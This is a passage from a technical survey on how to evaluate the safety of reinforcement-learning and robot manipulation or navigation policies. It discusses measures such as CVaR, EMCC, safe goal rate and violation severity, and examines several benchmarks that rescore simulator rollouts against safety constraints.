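Both policies satisfy the constraint exactly. The last row shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. The evaluator chooses what share of outcomes to include, here the worst 5%.

The over-limit rate distinguishes the two policies, but it could also mislead. If the steady policy had a cost of 26 per episode, its over-limit rate would be 100%, compared with 5% for the erratic policy. Whether the steady policy would then be worse depends on what the cost represents. It may well be worse if each unit is a second of annoying noise, but if each unit is a second of pressing against somebody's chest, an episode with a cost of 500 could kill them.

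For finished policies, Eckel and colleagues report the mean cost of the worst half of episodes. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a simple robot drives to a goal, the algorithm CPO, which builds the constraint into each policy update, had a mean cost of 42.6 and a worst-half mean of 85.2. The worst-half mean is exactly twice the overall mean, so the better half of the episodes must have had zero cost. SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method, had a higher mean of 57.1 but a slightly lower worst-half mean of 83.0. The two methods are therefore about equally unsafe in their bad episodes, although CPO looks clearly safer by mean cost.

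These figures come from ten episodes in each of three training runs. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the mean of the worst 5%, because 5% of ten is half an episode. Rare failures are generally hard to measure for this reason, and confidence intervals show how uncertain the estimates are.

### Long violations and brief ones

Two policies can also spend the same number of steps in a forbidden area in different ways. One might stay there for a long stretch, while the other repeatedly touches the edge and leaves. Eckel and colleagues developed a measure for this difference, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculate it as follows:

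1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes that the algorithm collects between updates.
3. Average these maxima over a third of the training, keeping only the worst 10% of batches.

The experiments used Circle2D, a small simulated world where the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle but incurs a cost of 1 for each step in the forbidden zone around it. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm designed to limit the cost of bad episodes, both had a cost rate of 0.11, or about 110,000 unsafe steps each over a million training steps. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. In an episode of the maximum 50 steps, these values correspond to 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row.

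This contrast is more convincing because CPO had the lower EMCC even though it collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected only one. The maximum of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so larger batches tend to raise EMCC. EMCC is therefore unreliable for comparing these two types of algorithm in general, unless the evaluator uses batches of equal size.

A low EMCC doesn't mean that a policy is safe. Late in training, TRPO-Lag (TRPO with the classical Lagrangian rule) had the lowest EMCC on three of the four levels. On one of these levels its EMCC was 0.18, or 9 steps out of 50, and the finished policy's cost was also exactly 9, above the limit of 5. The agent had learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden zone, and did so repeatedly. Eckel and colleagues recognise this limitation and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

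They also argue that long violations are more harmful than occasional brief ones, and that the algorithm learns more about where the boundary lies from brief visits. The first claim is right for hazards like heat or sustained pressure, where harm builds up over time. But if the forbidden area contains a spinning blade, ten brief visits are probably worse than one long one, although EMCC would rank the long one as worse.

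Dividing by episode length also lets EMCC account for episodes that end early. In some tasks an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a robot that falls immediately has little time to accumulate cost. Early in training on a hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, another algorithm, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76, so it spent a larger part of its episodes in unbroken violation.

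### Recovering from a violation

Belouadah and colleagues study what happens after the cost exceeds the limit. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds a correction whenever the policy is over the limit, and the size of the correction depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy. They evaluate it with three measures. Let Cₖ be the average cost per episode in epoch k, which is a block of 20,000 training steps, and let K be the number of epochs they count.

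- Violation frequency = (1/K) Σ 1[Cₖ > d]. This is the share of epochs over the limit, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety = e − s, where the cost rises above the limit in epoch s and returns to it in epoch e.
- Reward preservation = J_after / J_before, the policy's return after the recovery divided by its return before.

The second and third measures are best read together, because a policy can often recover quickly by no longer performing its task. For example, a time to safety of two epochs is less impressive if the return has halved.

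An algorithm that recovers faster from safety violations can still have more of them. In a task where a simple robot has to press the right button, CSPO took an average of 3.7 epochs to recover, or about 74,000 steps, while PPO-Lag took 5.1 epochs. But CSPO had 104 violations, compared with about 83 for PPO-Lag. If each violation is an epoch over the limit, as the totals suggest, CSPO went over the limit on roughly 28 separate occasions and PPO-Lag on 16. On a simulated running robot, CSPO took longer to recover than an algorithm called APPO, 8.2 epochs compared with 3.2, but had about half as many violations.

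Reward preservation is harder to interpret. The ratio is unstable when the return is close to zero and misleading when it is negative. A policy whose return falls from −1 to −2 has a reward preservation of 2, which looks like an improvement. On a task where CSPO's final return was only 0.70, its reward preservation averaged 1.005 with a standard deviation of 0.347, so the average is a poor guide to individual recoveries. The difference in return would be a more reliable measure in such cases.

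Averaging cost over epochs can also change the violation rate considerably. Suppose an epoch contains 20 episodes and the limit is 25. The erratic policy above exceeds the limit in 5% of episodes but in about 26% of epochs, because two bad episodes are enough to push an epoch's average over the limit. A policy that has a cost of 10 in half of its episodes and 30 in the other half exceeds the limit in 50% of episodes but in fewer than 1% of epochs. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts episodes or epochs.

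### Counting safe goals

None of these cost measures shows whether the robot did its job. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, propose counting the training episodes that reach the goal within the cost budget:

safe goal count = Σᵢ 1[episode i reaches the goal and Cᵢ ≤ d]

The safe goal rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal within the cost budget, averaged over a recent stretch of training. If there are several constraints, the episode must stay within every budget. The measure resembles the safe success rate but is more lenient when the budget is above zero. In the experiments the budget was 5, so an episode counted as safe could include five steps in a forbidden area.

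They tested the measure in simulated rooms that the agent had to cross while avoiding forbidden cells. Their algorithm, SafeDSR, separately learns where the agent is likely to go and the cost of being there. SafeDQN is a simpler version without this separation, and TRPO-PID combines TRPO with the PID rule. The table gives results after 500,000 steps, averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

| Rooms and algorithm | Goals reached | Safe goals | Final average cost |
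|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One room, PPO-Lag | 25,754 | 1,012 | 18.0 |
| One room, TRPO-PID | 7,514 | 6,899 | 0.3 |
| One room, SafeDQN | 15,966 | 8,164 | 5.2 |
| One room, SafeDSR | 6,714 | 3,792 | 4.0 |
| Two rooms, PPO-Lag | 10,034 | about 4 | 36.7 |
| Two rooms, TRPO-PID | 15 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Two rooms, SafeDQN | 1,213 | 98 | 3.2 |
| Two rooms, SafeDSR | 3,491 | 2,138 | 2.8 |

In one room, PPO-Lag reached the goal more than three times as often as TRPO-PID, but only about 4% of its goals were safe, compared with about 92% of TRPO-PID's. TRPO-PID therefore ranks higher when only safe goals are counted.

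Counting safe goals also favours algorithms that finish episodes quickly, because each algorithm had the same number of steps and shorter episodes left time for more attempts. SafeDQN had the most safe goals in one room, although nearly half of its goals were unsafe and its final average cost was slightly over the budget. By the end of training, TRPO-PID had a safe goal rate of over 80% and SafeDQN about 70%. The count is useful for judging the whole learning process, but the rate near the end is closer to what a user of the finished policy would care about.

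Girstl and colleagues say that their measure is robust because it discards extreme outliers. This makes comparisons between algorithms more stable, but the outliers may be the most important episodes for safety. The measure excludes an episode with a cost of 6 just as it excludes one with a cost of 900, so it should be reported with the mean excess or the CVaR.

The results for two rooms heavily favour SafeDSR, but the comparison is uneven. Girstl and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned SafeDSR for this work and ran most of its competitors with default settings. In additional experiments, they gave the competitors five times as many training steps, and only SafeDQN improved much. More training alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap, although better settings might have.

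The same study shows how a constraint changes generalisation, since the task can stay the same while the forbidden area moves, as when someone leaves a pallet on a warehouse robot's usual route. Girstl and colleagues trained SafeDSR with a diamond-shaped forbidden area and then changed the shape, in one test swapping the forbidden and permitted areas apart from small connections at the start and the goal. They examined the agent's paths after updating only its estimates of reward and cost, after also adjusting λ, and after retraining everything. They did not compare rewards before and after the change, because a new forbidden area can make the task easier or harder by any amount. The safe goal rate is easier to compare because its definition stays the same, but it will also fall if the only safe route becomes harder to find.

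### Training, the finished policy and efficiency

An algorithm that is safer during training can produce a less safe finished policy. In the Circle2D comparison, CPO had shorter violations during training, but its finished policy had an average cost of 8.3, over the limit of 5. WCSAC's finished policy had a cost of 0.01 and earned a higher return. On these numbers, WCSAC is the better choice if training happens entirely in a simulator. If the robot has to learn among people, WCSAC's long violations during training matter, and both algorithms may be unacceptable.

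One reason for such differences is that algorithms add randomness during training to discover better behaviour. SafeDSR and SafeDQN still chose a random action a quarter of the time late in training. Their safe goal rates of about 70% reflect these random actions, so the same policies might do better without them. Girstl and colleagues suggest that the PID methods did better in one room because they adjust λ in a more sophisticated way. The random actions could also explain part of the gap. Testing the finished policies without random actions would help to settle this.

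Violation counts also depend on which part of training the evaluator includes. CSPO's violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, or three million of ten million steps. That is reasonable for studying how steadily an algorithm behaves once it has roughly learned the task. But for several algorithms, Eckel and colleagues found the longest violations early in training, which CSPO's measure excludes. Anyone who plans to train on a physical robot should therefore count violations from the first step.

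A finished policy can have a lower average cost than another but violate the cost limit more often. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested finished policies on a simulated swimming robot, TRPO with the PID rule had a lower average cost than PPO with the same rule (21.3 compared with 22.4) but a higher violation rate (38% compared with 28%). If the limit was 25, as in their default settings, both policies met it on average but often broke it. Their theoretical analysis also concerns the average cost over episodes, and they state that they don't claim safety in every individual episode.

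Researchers usually measure efficiency by the number of training steps an algorithm needs to reach a given return. When safety is a goal, we should instead count the steps until the policy both reaches that return and stays within its cost limit. In the one-room task, the seven best algorithms all reliably found the goal after about 250,000 steps, so they were about equally efficient by the usual measure. But their safe goal rates differed widely, and some algorithms that looked promising halfway through training later stopped finding safe routes.

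The second number is the total cost of learning, which is the cost rate multiplied by the number of steps. Suppose algorithm A needs one million steps to produce an acceptable policy, with a cost rate of 0.10, and algorithm B needs two million steps, with a cost rate of 0.02. The total cost is 100,000 for A and 40,000 for B. A is clearly better in a simulator, because simulated collisions do no damage and A needs half the computing time. B may well be better on a physical robot, because it does less than half the damage, although it takes twice as long.

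For a fair comparison, both numbers should be counted up to the same event. If an evaluator measures cost over a fixed number of steps, an algorithm that learns a safe policy early can spend most of those steps acting safely. The safe steps lower its cost rate, although they don't undo the harm it did earlier in training.

### One score or several

The best argument for a single score is that developers who tune an algorithm may try hundreds of settings and need a rule for choosing between them. Girstl and colleagues point out that when reward and cost are reported separately, it is often unclear whether a little more cost is acceptable in return for more reward. The safe goal count gives an immediate ranking. It also makes ablation studies, which test whether removing a component makes an algorithm worse, easy to interpret.

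The score still assumes a particular trade-off between cost and reward. With a budget of 5, the first five units of cost don't lower the score, but a sixth reduces a successful episode's score to that of an episode that never reached the goal. This rule may be sensible for some tasks, but it still needs to be justified.

A common compromise is to treat the cost limit as a pass mark. Belouadah and colleagues look for the highest return among the algorithms whose average cost is within the limit. In a task where a car drives to a goal, PPO-Lag had a higher return than CSPO (27.7 compared with 27.1), but its average cost of 26.8 was over the limit of 25. CSPO's average cost was 24.0, so CSPO ranks higher. However, the 95% confidence interval for PPO-Lag's cost runs from 24.8 to 28.8, so PPO-Lag may meet the limit. The rule disqualifies it over a small and uncertain difference, and would treat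 an algorithm with a cost of 300 the same way.

Separate numbers for the frequency and size of violations can be more informative than a single score, even in an ablation study. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed two components of ADRC in turn on the racing-car task. The complete method exceeded the limit 33% of the time, with a mean excess of 5.8. These figures rose to 65% and 14.0 without the gradual tightening of the target, and to 54% and 15.2 without the component that sets the strength of the disturbance estimate. Removing the first component therefore increased the frequency of violations more, while removing the second may have increased their size slightly more. With a single score, the ranking of the two components would depend on how the score weighted frequency against size.

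A reasonable approach is to use a single score for tuning, fix it before the comparison starts, and publish the separate numbers with the results. In the two-room results, for example, PPO-Lag and TRPO-PID both had almost no safe goals, so they look equally bad on the single score. But PPO-Lag reached the goal about 10,000 times by walking through the forbidden cells, while TRPO-PID stayed out of them and hardly ever arrived. A developer would probably need to make PPO-Lag more cautious and TRPO-PID less so.

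## Existing simulator benchmarks rescored for safety

A simulator computes contact forces and object positions at every step of a rollout, even if the benchmark only reports whether the robot finished its task. An evaluator can record these signals and check them against safety constraints afterwards. The tasks, starting states, success rule and policy stay the same, so the success rates remain comparable with published ones. This check can reveal safety violations in rollouts that the benchmark counted as successes.

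*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, whose one-armed mobile robot works in kitchens, for safety. It tested 18 VLAs on LIBERO, with 800 rollouts each, and nine on RoboCasa-365, with 900 each.

### Which constraints apply to a task

SafeVLA-Bench has eight constraints. The last column shows where its designers consider a violation clearly severe.

| Constraint | Limit | Clearly severe |
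|---|---:|---:|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Tilt of an object while the robot carries it | 15° | 30° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Torque at a joint | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
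| Contact between parts of the arm | none | any |

A force of 200 N is roughly the weight of a 20 kg object. The figure comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, although these scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues set all the limits before testing any policy, so they didn't choose the limits to suit the results.

Some tasks require behaviour that a constraint forbids. For example, a robot has to tilt a wine bottle by about 60° to slide it into a rack. A constraint can also be unnecessary, such as a tilt limit for a sealed carton, which tilting doesn't harm. The benchmark therefore labels each task with its type of action and the objects involved, and uses fixed rules to switch constraints on or off based on these labels. Between three and seven constraints apply to each task.

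This avoids many false violations but can miss real ones, because each constraint is on or off for the whole episode. In one LIBERO task, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it. Turning the knob moves part of the scene, so the displacement constraint is off throughout, and the robot could push something else aside with the pot without the push counting as a violation.

LIBERO's safety scores depend on only four of the constraints, because LIBERO doesn't provide the two separate furniture forces and no policy tested on it exceeded the limits on slip or torque.

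### How severe a violation is

Fan and colleagues write the constraints in signal temporal logic, the kind of formal language that Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied to the bowl-pushing robot. The force constraint reads "at every moment of the episode, the force is below 200 N". Its robustness ρ is again the smallest margin over the episode:

ρ = minₜ (200 − force at time t)

A rollout with a peak force of 180 N has a robustness of 20, and one with a peak of 250 N has a robustness of −50. The tilt constraint applies only while the robot is carrying the object, so any moment when it isn't counts as satisfying the rule.

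These margins have different units, so an excess of 50 N can't be compared directly with an excess of 3 mm. The Violation Severity Index (VSI) converts each one to a number from 0 to 1. If τ is the limit and s is the clearly severe value, which the benchmark calls the severe anchor, then

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − τ|)

For a peak force of 250 N, d = 50 / |400 − 200| = 0.25. A peak of 201 N gives 0.005, and any peak of 400 N or more gives 1.

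A rollout's score is its worst value across the applicable constraints. If the robot with the 250 N peak also tilted a cup by 20° while carrying it, the tilt would give 5/15, or about 0.33, which would be the rollout's score. A policy's VSI is the average score over all its rollouts, with safe ones scoring 0, so it equals the violation rate multiplied by the average score of the unsafe rollouts.

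Dividing a policy's VSI by its violation rate gives the average severity of its unsafe rollouts. On RoboCasa-365, the VLA π₀ had a VSI of 0.318 and violated a constraint in 55.9% of its rollouts, so its unsafe rollouts had an average severity of about 0.57, compared with 0.40 for π₀.₅. However, π₀ had fewer unsafe successes, at 12.3% of rollouts compared with 19.8% for π₀.₅.

The index is less useful for comparing different kinds of harm. Nudging a neighbouring plate by 10 mm, a 400 N blow, and any contact between two parts of the arm all score 1. Fan and colleagues say that the severe values don't represent equal amounts of harm. A rollout with one bad violation can also score the same as a rollout with ten.

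### What the scores show

Fifteen of the 18 policies on LIBERO had success rates above 90%, and each of these was unsafe in 18% to 28% of its rollouts. The safest, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of rollouts and had at least one violation in 18.0%. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded far more often than the older OpenVLA-7B (94.2% compared with 69.4%) but was also unsafe more often (28.0% compared with 22.6%).

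On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

| Policy | Success | No violation | Unsafe success | Safe success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | **81.9%** | 50.1% | 37.7% | **44.2%** |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% | 37.2% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% | 33.7% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | **53.1%** | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% | 29.0% |
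| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 26.3% | 20.9% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| π₀ | 32.4% | 44.1% | **12.3%** | 20.1% |

Fan and colleagues emphasise that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first by success but only sixth of nine by the share of rollouts without a violation. The sixth place means little because the top six policies are within three percentage points of each other, and the 95% interval for each is about three points either way. The measure also counts safe failures, which make up more than half of GigaWorld-Policy-0.1's violation-free rollouts, compared with about an eighth of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is clearly first by safe success rate.

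Policies that succeeded more often were hardly any safer. Across five of these policies, run from the same starting states, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of rollouts without a violation stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Nearly half of each policy's successes were unsafe.

Within a single suite of tasks, Kendall's rank correlation between success and safety was 0.34, so if two policies are picked at random, the more successful one is also the safer one about two times in three. The correlation across all suites combined was higher, at 0.53, but mostly because RoboCasa-365 is harder and lowers both scores.

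Failures were still more likely than successes to involve a violation. In the rollouts that Fan and colleagues pooled, 58% of failures contained one, compared with 22% of successes. The averages for LIBERO alone imply similar rates, about 56% and 19%, so the difference doesn't just come from mixing an easy benchmark with a hard one. Fan and colleagues also found that idle policies had little effect on the scores. In 70 of 81 combinations of policy and suite, the robot touched something in every rollout.

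### Counting the opportunities for a violation

In SafeManip, Huang and colleagues also rescore rollouts of seven policies on RoboCasa-365 and LIBERO. They divide the number of violations by the number of times the relevant rule came into force, because a policy that rarely picks anything up has few chances to drop it.

Suppose policy A grasps an object in 90 of 100 rollouts and loses its grip in 18, while policy B grasps one in 20 of 100 and loses its grip in 10. B looks safer per rollout, with a violation rate of 10% compared with A's 18%. This rate measures how often something goes wrong in use. Per grasp, which measures how careful the policy is when it acts, B is much worse, at 50% compared with 20%.

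One of the ten rule templates on Huang and colleagues' project page requires the robot to keep a stable grip on an object from grasp to release. The method checks only whether the rule was followed, so it doesn't measure the severity of a violation. Its results, like SafeVLA-Bench's, show that higher success doesn't necessarily mean safer execution.

### Inexact forces and debatable limits

Simulated contact forces are inexact, especially in brief impacts. On LIBERO, the median force violation in SafeVLA-Bench lasted one control step, a twentieth of a second. The simulator calculates contact once per step, which smooths out short impacts. Fan and colleagues accept that the peak forces are partly artefacts of the software, so they rescored the rollouts, counting a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365.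 But 10 to 22% of rollouts by the fifteen best LIBERO policies were still unsafe, as were 26 to 46% of successful rollouts on RoboCasa-365.

They also changed the limits and rescored the same rollouts:

| Limits | LIBERO: no violation | RoboCasa-365: no violation | RoboCasa-365: unsafe share of successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default | 78.1% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
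| Force 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% | 25.5% |
| Displacement 50 mm | 84.5% | 49.3% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 79.1% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| All relaxed | 94.9% | 81.8% | 19.0% |

The average violation rate on LIBERO could therefore be 5% or 39%, depending on the limits, so a figure such as "22% unsafe" is meaningless unless the limits are given with it.

Fan and colleagues argue that the rankings are more robust. Under moderate changes to the limits, the average rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.84. But this average includes cases where no score changed, such as relaxing a torque limit that no policy reached, and without them it was 0.75. When the force limit rose to 500 N, the policy with the fewest unsafe rollouts changed in all five suites. The best policies often have similar scores, so ranking first is weak evidence that a policy is the safest.

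Adding a new constraint takes little computing, but justifying it is hard. Fan and colleagues tried limiting the twisting force in contacts, and rescoring 600 stored rollouts took 1.3 seconds. They left the limit out of the safety score because it came from the arm's joints and they had no good reason to apply it to contacts.

A small physical trial provides some support for the simulated results. Fan and colleagues ran 40 rollouts on a low-cost arm and judged from video whether it dropped the target or moved other objects. Four of the 26 successful rollouts were unsafe. The arm had no force sensors, so the trial couldn't check the simulated forces. *SafeLab*, a separate benchmark of laboratory tasks, reports that simulated and physical safety outcomes agreed in 86% of 50 replays. This figure is hard to interpret without the share of physical replays that were safe, because if most were,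 a simulator that always predicted safety would also have a high agreement rate.

### Tasks where every success is unsafe

Some tasks may be impossible to complete without a violation. For each task, Fan and colleagues looked for the policy with the smallest share of unsafe successes. On 15 of 58 tasks, even this policy was unsafe in at least 20% of its successes. In the RoboCasa-365 task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every success by every policy was unsafe.

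The cause could be the task, the limit, or a behaviour that all the policies share. The microwave results suggest that the task isn't always the cause. The robot has to press the start button, and the best policy was unsafe in 57.1% of its successes. People press such buttons with far less than 200 N, so if excessive force caused these violations, either the policies press much too hard or the simulator exaggerates the force. In a cluttered scene, however, the robot may have to push a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm to reach its target.

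Scoring careful human demonstrations of the same tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. If people also violate the constraint nearly every time, the evaluator should probably change the constraint or the task. If they don't, the policies have room to improve.

### Training on the safety scores

Fan and colleagues also tested whether they could use the scores to make a policy safer. They ran π₀.₅ 1,600 times on LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the robot moves a bowl from various places to a plate. The policy succeeded in 1,577 rollouts, but 202 of these successes were unsafe, almost always because the robot pushed another object by more than 5 mm.

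They then formed 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting state, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to move the policy towards the safe actions and away from the unsafe ones. Ordinary success labels couldn't have done this, because both rollouts in each pair succeeded.

On 200 test rollouts, DPO raised the share without a violation from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three training runs (88.5%, 89.5% and 94.5%), while the success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. Imitating safe successes gave between 86.0% and 88.0% without a violation, depending on how the researchers selected those successes. DPO is probably better, but the evidence is limited because its worst run was only half a percentage point above the best imitation run.

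The same scoring system labelled the training data and evaluated the result, and the test used the same ten tasks as training, with new starting states. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to avoid bumping into nearby objects on tasks it was trained on, but not whether it would press less hard or behave more safely on other tasks.

The test set-up also affected the results. The original π₀.₅ had no violations in 75.5% of Spatial rollouts in the main benchmark and 85.0% in this test, which used different starting states and a longer time limit. This difference is larger than the average improvement from training, so the trained policy's 90.8% should be compared only with the 85.0%.

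### Robots that slide along walls

Navigation benchmarks have a setting that can affect success far more than most limits affect safety scores. In vision-and-language navigation, a robot follows an instruction such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) rescores six published policies on this task and calls the resulting benchmark VLN-SAFE. A rollout succeeds if the robot stops within 3 m of the goal.

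The simulator has a map of the floor area that the robot's body can occupy, and a collision occurs when the edge of this area cuts a forward step short. Under the usual setting, sliding, the robot then keeps moving along the wall or furniture, while under the blocking setting it stays roughly where it was.

| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Unsafe share of successes, sliding | Unsafe share of successes, blocking |
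|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OmniNav | **67.5%** | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | **50.5%** | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

With sliding enabled, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes contained a collision. Switching to blocking reduced success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav fell from first place to third. Pham and colleagues found only three papers that stated which setting they had used, so many published success rates may not be comparable.

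The unsafe share of successes fell for five of the six policies under blocking, although the robots did not become more careful. Episodes in which the robot had previously slid past an obstacle often became failures and so no longer counted as successes. For StreamVLN, the unsafe share fell from 38.5% to 17.6%, while collisions rose from 6.8% to 41.4% of its steps. Reporting only the unsafe share would make StreamVLN appear to have become safer.

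The definition of a collision matters just as much. Some navigation software records a collision only if the robot hardly moves after a forward command. When sliding is enabled, this test misses 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes that contain a collision. Using it would lower the share of ETP-R1's successes counted as unsafe from 41.7% to 6.4%.

On a second benchmark, with longer routes and a robot of a different size, ETP-R1's success rate was almost the same, at 64.4%, but 79.1% of its successes were unsafe, nearly twice the share on the first benchmark. The success rate alone would not have shown this difference. The comparison isn't a clean test of generalisation, because a longer route gives the robot more chances to hit something.

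These collisions carry no information about force or damage, and the scenes contain no moving people.

### Predicting and preventing collisions

Pham and colleagues asked whether any signal available to the robot could predict a collision within its next three actions. The policy's scores for its possible actions were poor predictors, with AUROC values between 0.30 and 0.67. Reversing the prediction could make a value well below 0.5 useful, but the direction of the relationship varied between policies. Distances from the depth cameras predicted collisions better, with AUROC values of 0.76 to 0.83 on the main benchmark.

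The robot's movement history was the best predictor there, at 0.86 to 0.98, because a robot that has just failed to move forward will almost certainly fail if it tries the same step again. But movement history can't predict the first collision at a new spot, so a robot that must avoid even one collision has to rely on the depth cameras.

The researchers combined the two signals in a guard, a program that checks each forward step before the robot takes it. The guard doesn't require retraining the policy. It rejects a step if the robot got stuck there before, or if the depth image shows less than 5 cm of clearance. The robot then looks for the nearest clear direction and, if it finds one, turns that way and takes a step. The policy then takes over again.

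With blocking, the guard removed 62 to 98% of collision steps across five policies and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points, mostly by freeing robots that would otherwise have stayed stuck. With sliding, it barely changed the success rate of four policies but raised their safe success rate by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

In tests with ETP-R1 under blocking, movement history alone raised success from 50.5% to 57.6% but left the safe success rate at 29.1%. Depth alone raised success only to 52.9%, but it raised the safe success rate to 39.2%, the same as with the full guard. A developer who measured only success might remove the depth check as useless.

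The guard can also increase the number of separate collisions. For OmniNav under blocking, collision steps fell from 18.7 to 7.1 per episode, but unbroken runs of collision steps rose from 3.4 to 6.3, because the guard replaced long pushes against an obstacle with several short contacts. Whether that is safer depends on the obstacle. Pham and colleagues recommend reporting both counts. They have not tested the guard on a physical robot.

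### Smaller and faster policies

Engineers compress large policies so that they run faster and fit on a robot's own computer. Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Run with Scissors*, tested whether compression makes policies less safe. They pruned the policies by setting two of every four weights to zero, a pattern that some processors can use to save time. They tested manipulation policies on LIBERO, and the navigation policy NaVILA on simulated legged robots.

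On LIBERO, an episode counted as unsafe if the arm hit something, a joint came very close to its limit, an object moved faster than 1 m/s, or the robot left a permitted region. In navigation, only collisions counted. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda pruning ranks weights by both their size and how active their inputs are.

| Policy | Pruning | Success | Unsafe episodes |
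|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | None | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA | Magnitude | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA | Wanda | 0.0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA | None | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA | Magnitude | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| NaVILA | Wanda | 0.0% | 46.0% |

The OpenVLA results come from the Spatial suite, where Fan and colleagues also tested OpenVLA. They found a similar success rate, 83.5%, but counted only 22.0% of rollouts as unsafe. The two studies count different events as unsafe, so their violation rates aren't comparable even for the same policy on the same tasks.

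Pruned robots also travelled farther, which gave them more chances to hit things. With Wanda pruning, NaVILA's average path grew from 11.7 to 17.6 m as the robot wandered into the wrong rooms. If the collision risk per metre had stayed the same, the longer path would have raised the unsafe rate from 23% to about 33%. The rate actually rose to 46%, so the robot probably also moved less safely.

Jabbour and colleagues then developed GlueStick, a repair that stores a compact approximation of the weights that pruning removed and adds their effect back when the policy runs. Across two manipulation policies, the repaired versions had an unsafe rate only 1.5 percentage points above that of the originals. But their average success rate was 40.4%, compared with about 76% before pruning, so an evaluator who looked only at safety would wrongly think the repair had almost fully worked.

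The largest reported speed gain and the manipulation safety results come from different versions of the correction. With the smaller correction, OpenVLA ran at 1.75 times its original speed and succeeded in 49.0% of Spatial episodes. The larger correction, used for the safety results, raised success to 60.2% but ran at only 1.48 times the original speed. A developer choosing between them would need the speed, success rate and unsafe rate for each.

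## Benchmarks built around safety requirements

Rescoring an existing benchmark can only reveal violations that its tasks make possible. If nothing fragile stands near the robot's path, even a reckless policy will look safe. Existing tasks also rarely depend on the order of events, so they can't test a rule such as "close the jar before lifting it" unless they happen to include an open jar. Fan and colleagues found other tasks where nearly every success was unsafe, which makes it hard to tell a careful policy from a careless one.

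Some groups therefore write new tasks that a robot can finish either safely or unsafely. ManiGuard, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 200 such tasks in simulated rooms, divided into six families.

| Family | Tasks | What the robot has to do | What it must not do |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Clutter | 55 | Fetch an item from crowded tableware | Topple or drop anything, or spill a liquid |
| Cabinet | 35 | Open a drawer, put an object in and close it | Topple or drop the object or an obstacle |
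| Lid | 30 | Cap a container and carry it | Lift it uncapped, or drop it |
| Stack | 28 | Take an object out of a stack | Topple or drop anything |
| Jar | 26 | Close a jar and carry it | Lift it open, tip it or drop it |
| Dusty | 26 | Wipe a container, then pour food into it | Touch or drop the food |

The benchmark also includes 40 demonstrations per task, and in each one the robot reaches the goal without a violation. Every task can therefore be completed safely, so a policy's low score can't be due to an impossible task.

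### From a written rule to a monitor

Peng and colleagues write their rules in linear temporal logic over finite traces, a formal language for statements about sequences of events that come to an end. The rule for the Jar family is

(jar on table **W** jar closed) ∧ **G** (jar intact)

**G** means "always". The jar is intact if it hasn't fallen to the floor and is within 30° of upright. **W** means "weak until", so the jar must stay on the table until it is closed, or to the end if it is never closed.

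A program turns each part of the rule into a monitor, a small machine that reads the simulator's state at every step. For the ordering part, the monitor works as follows:

1. It starts in a *waiting* state and stays there while the jar is open and on the table.
2. If the jar closes, the monitor moves to *satisfied* and remains there.
3. If the jar leaves the table while open, the monitor moves to *violated* and remains there.

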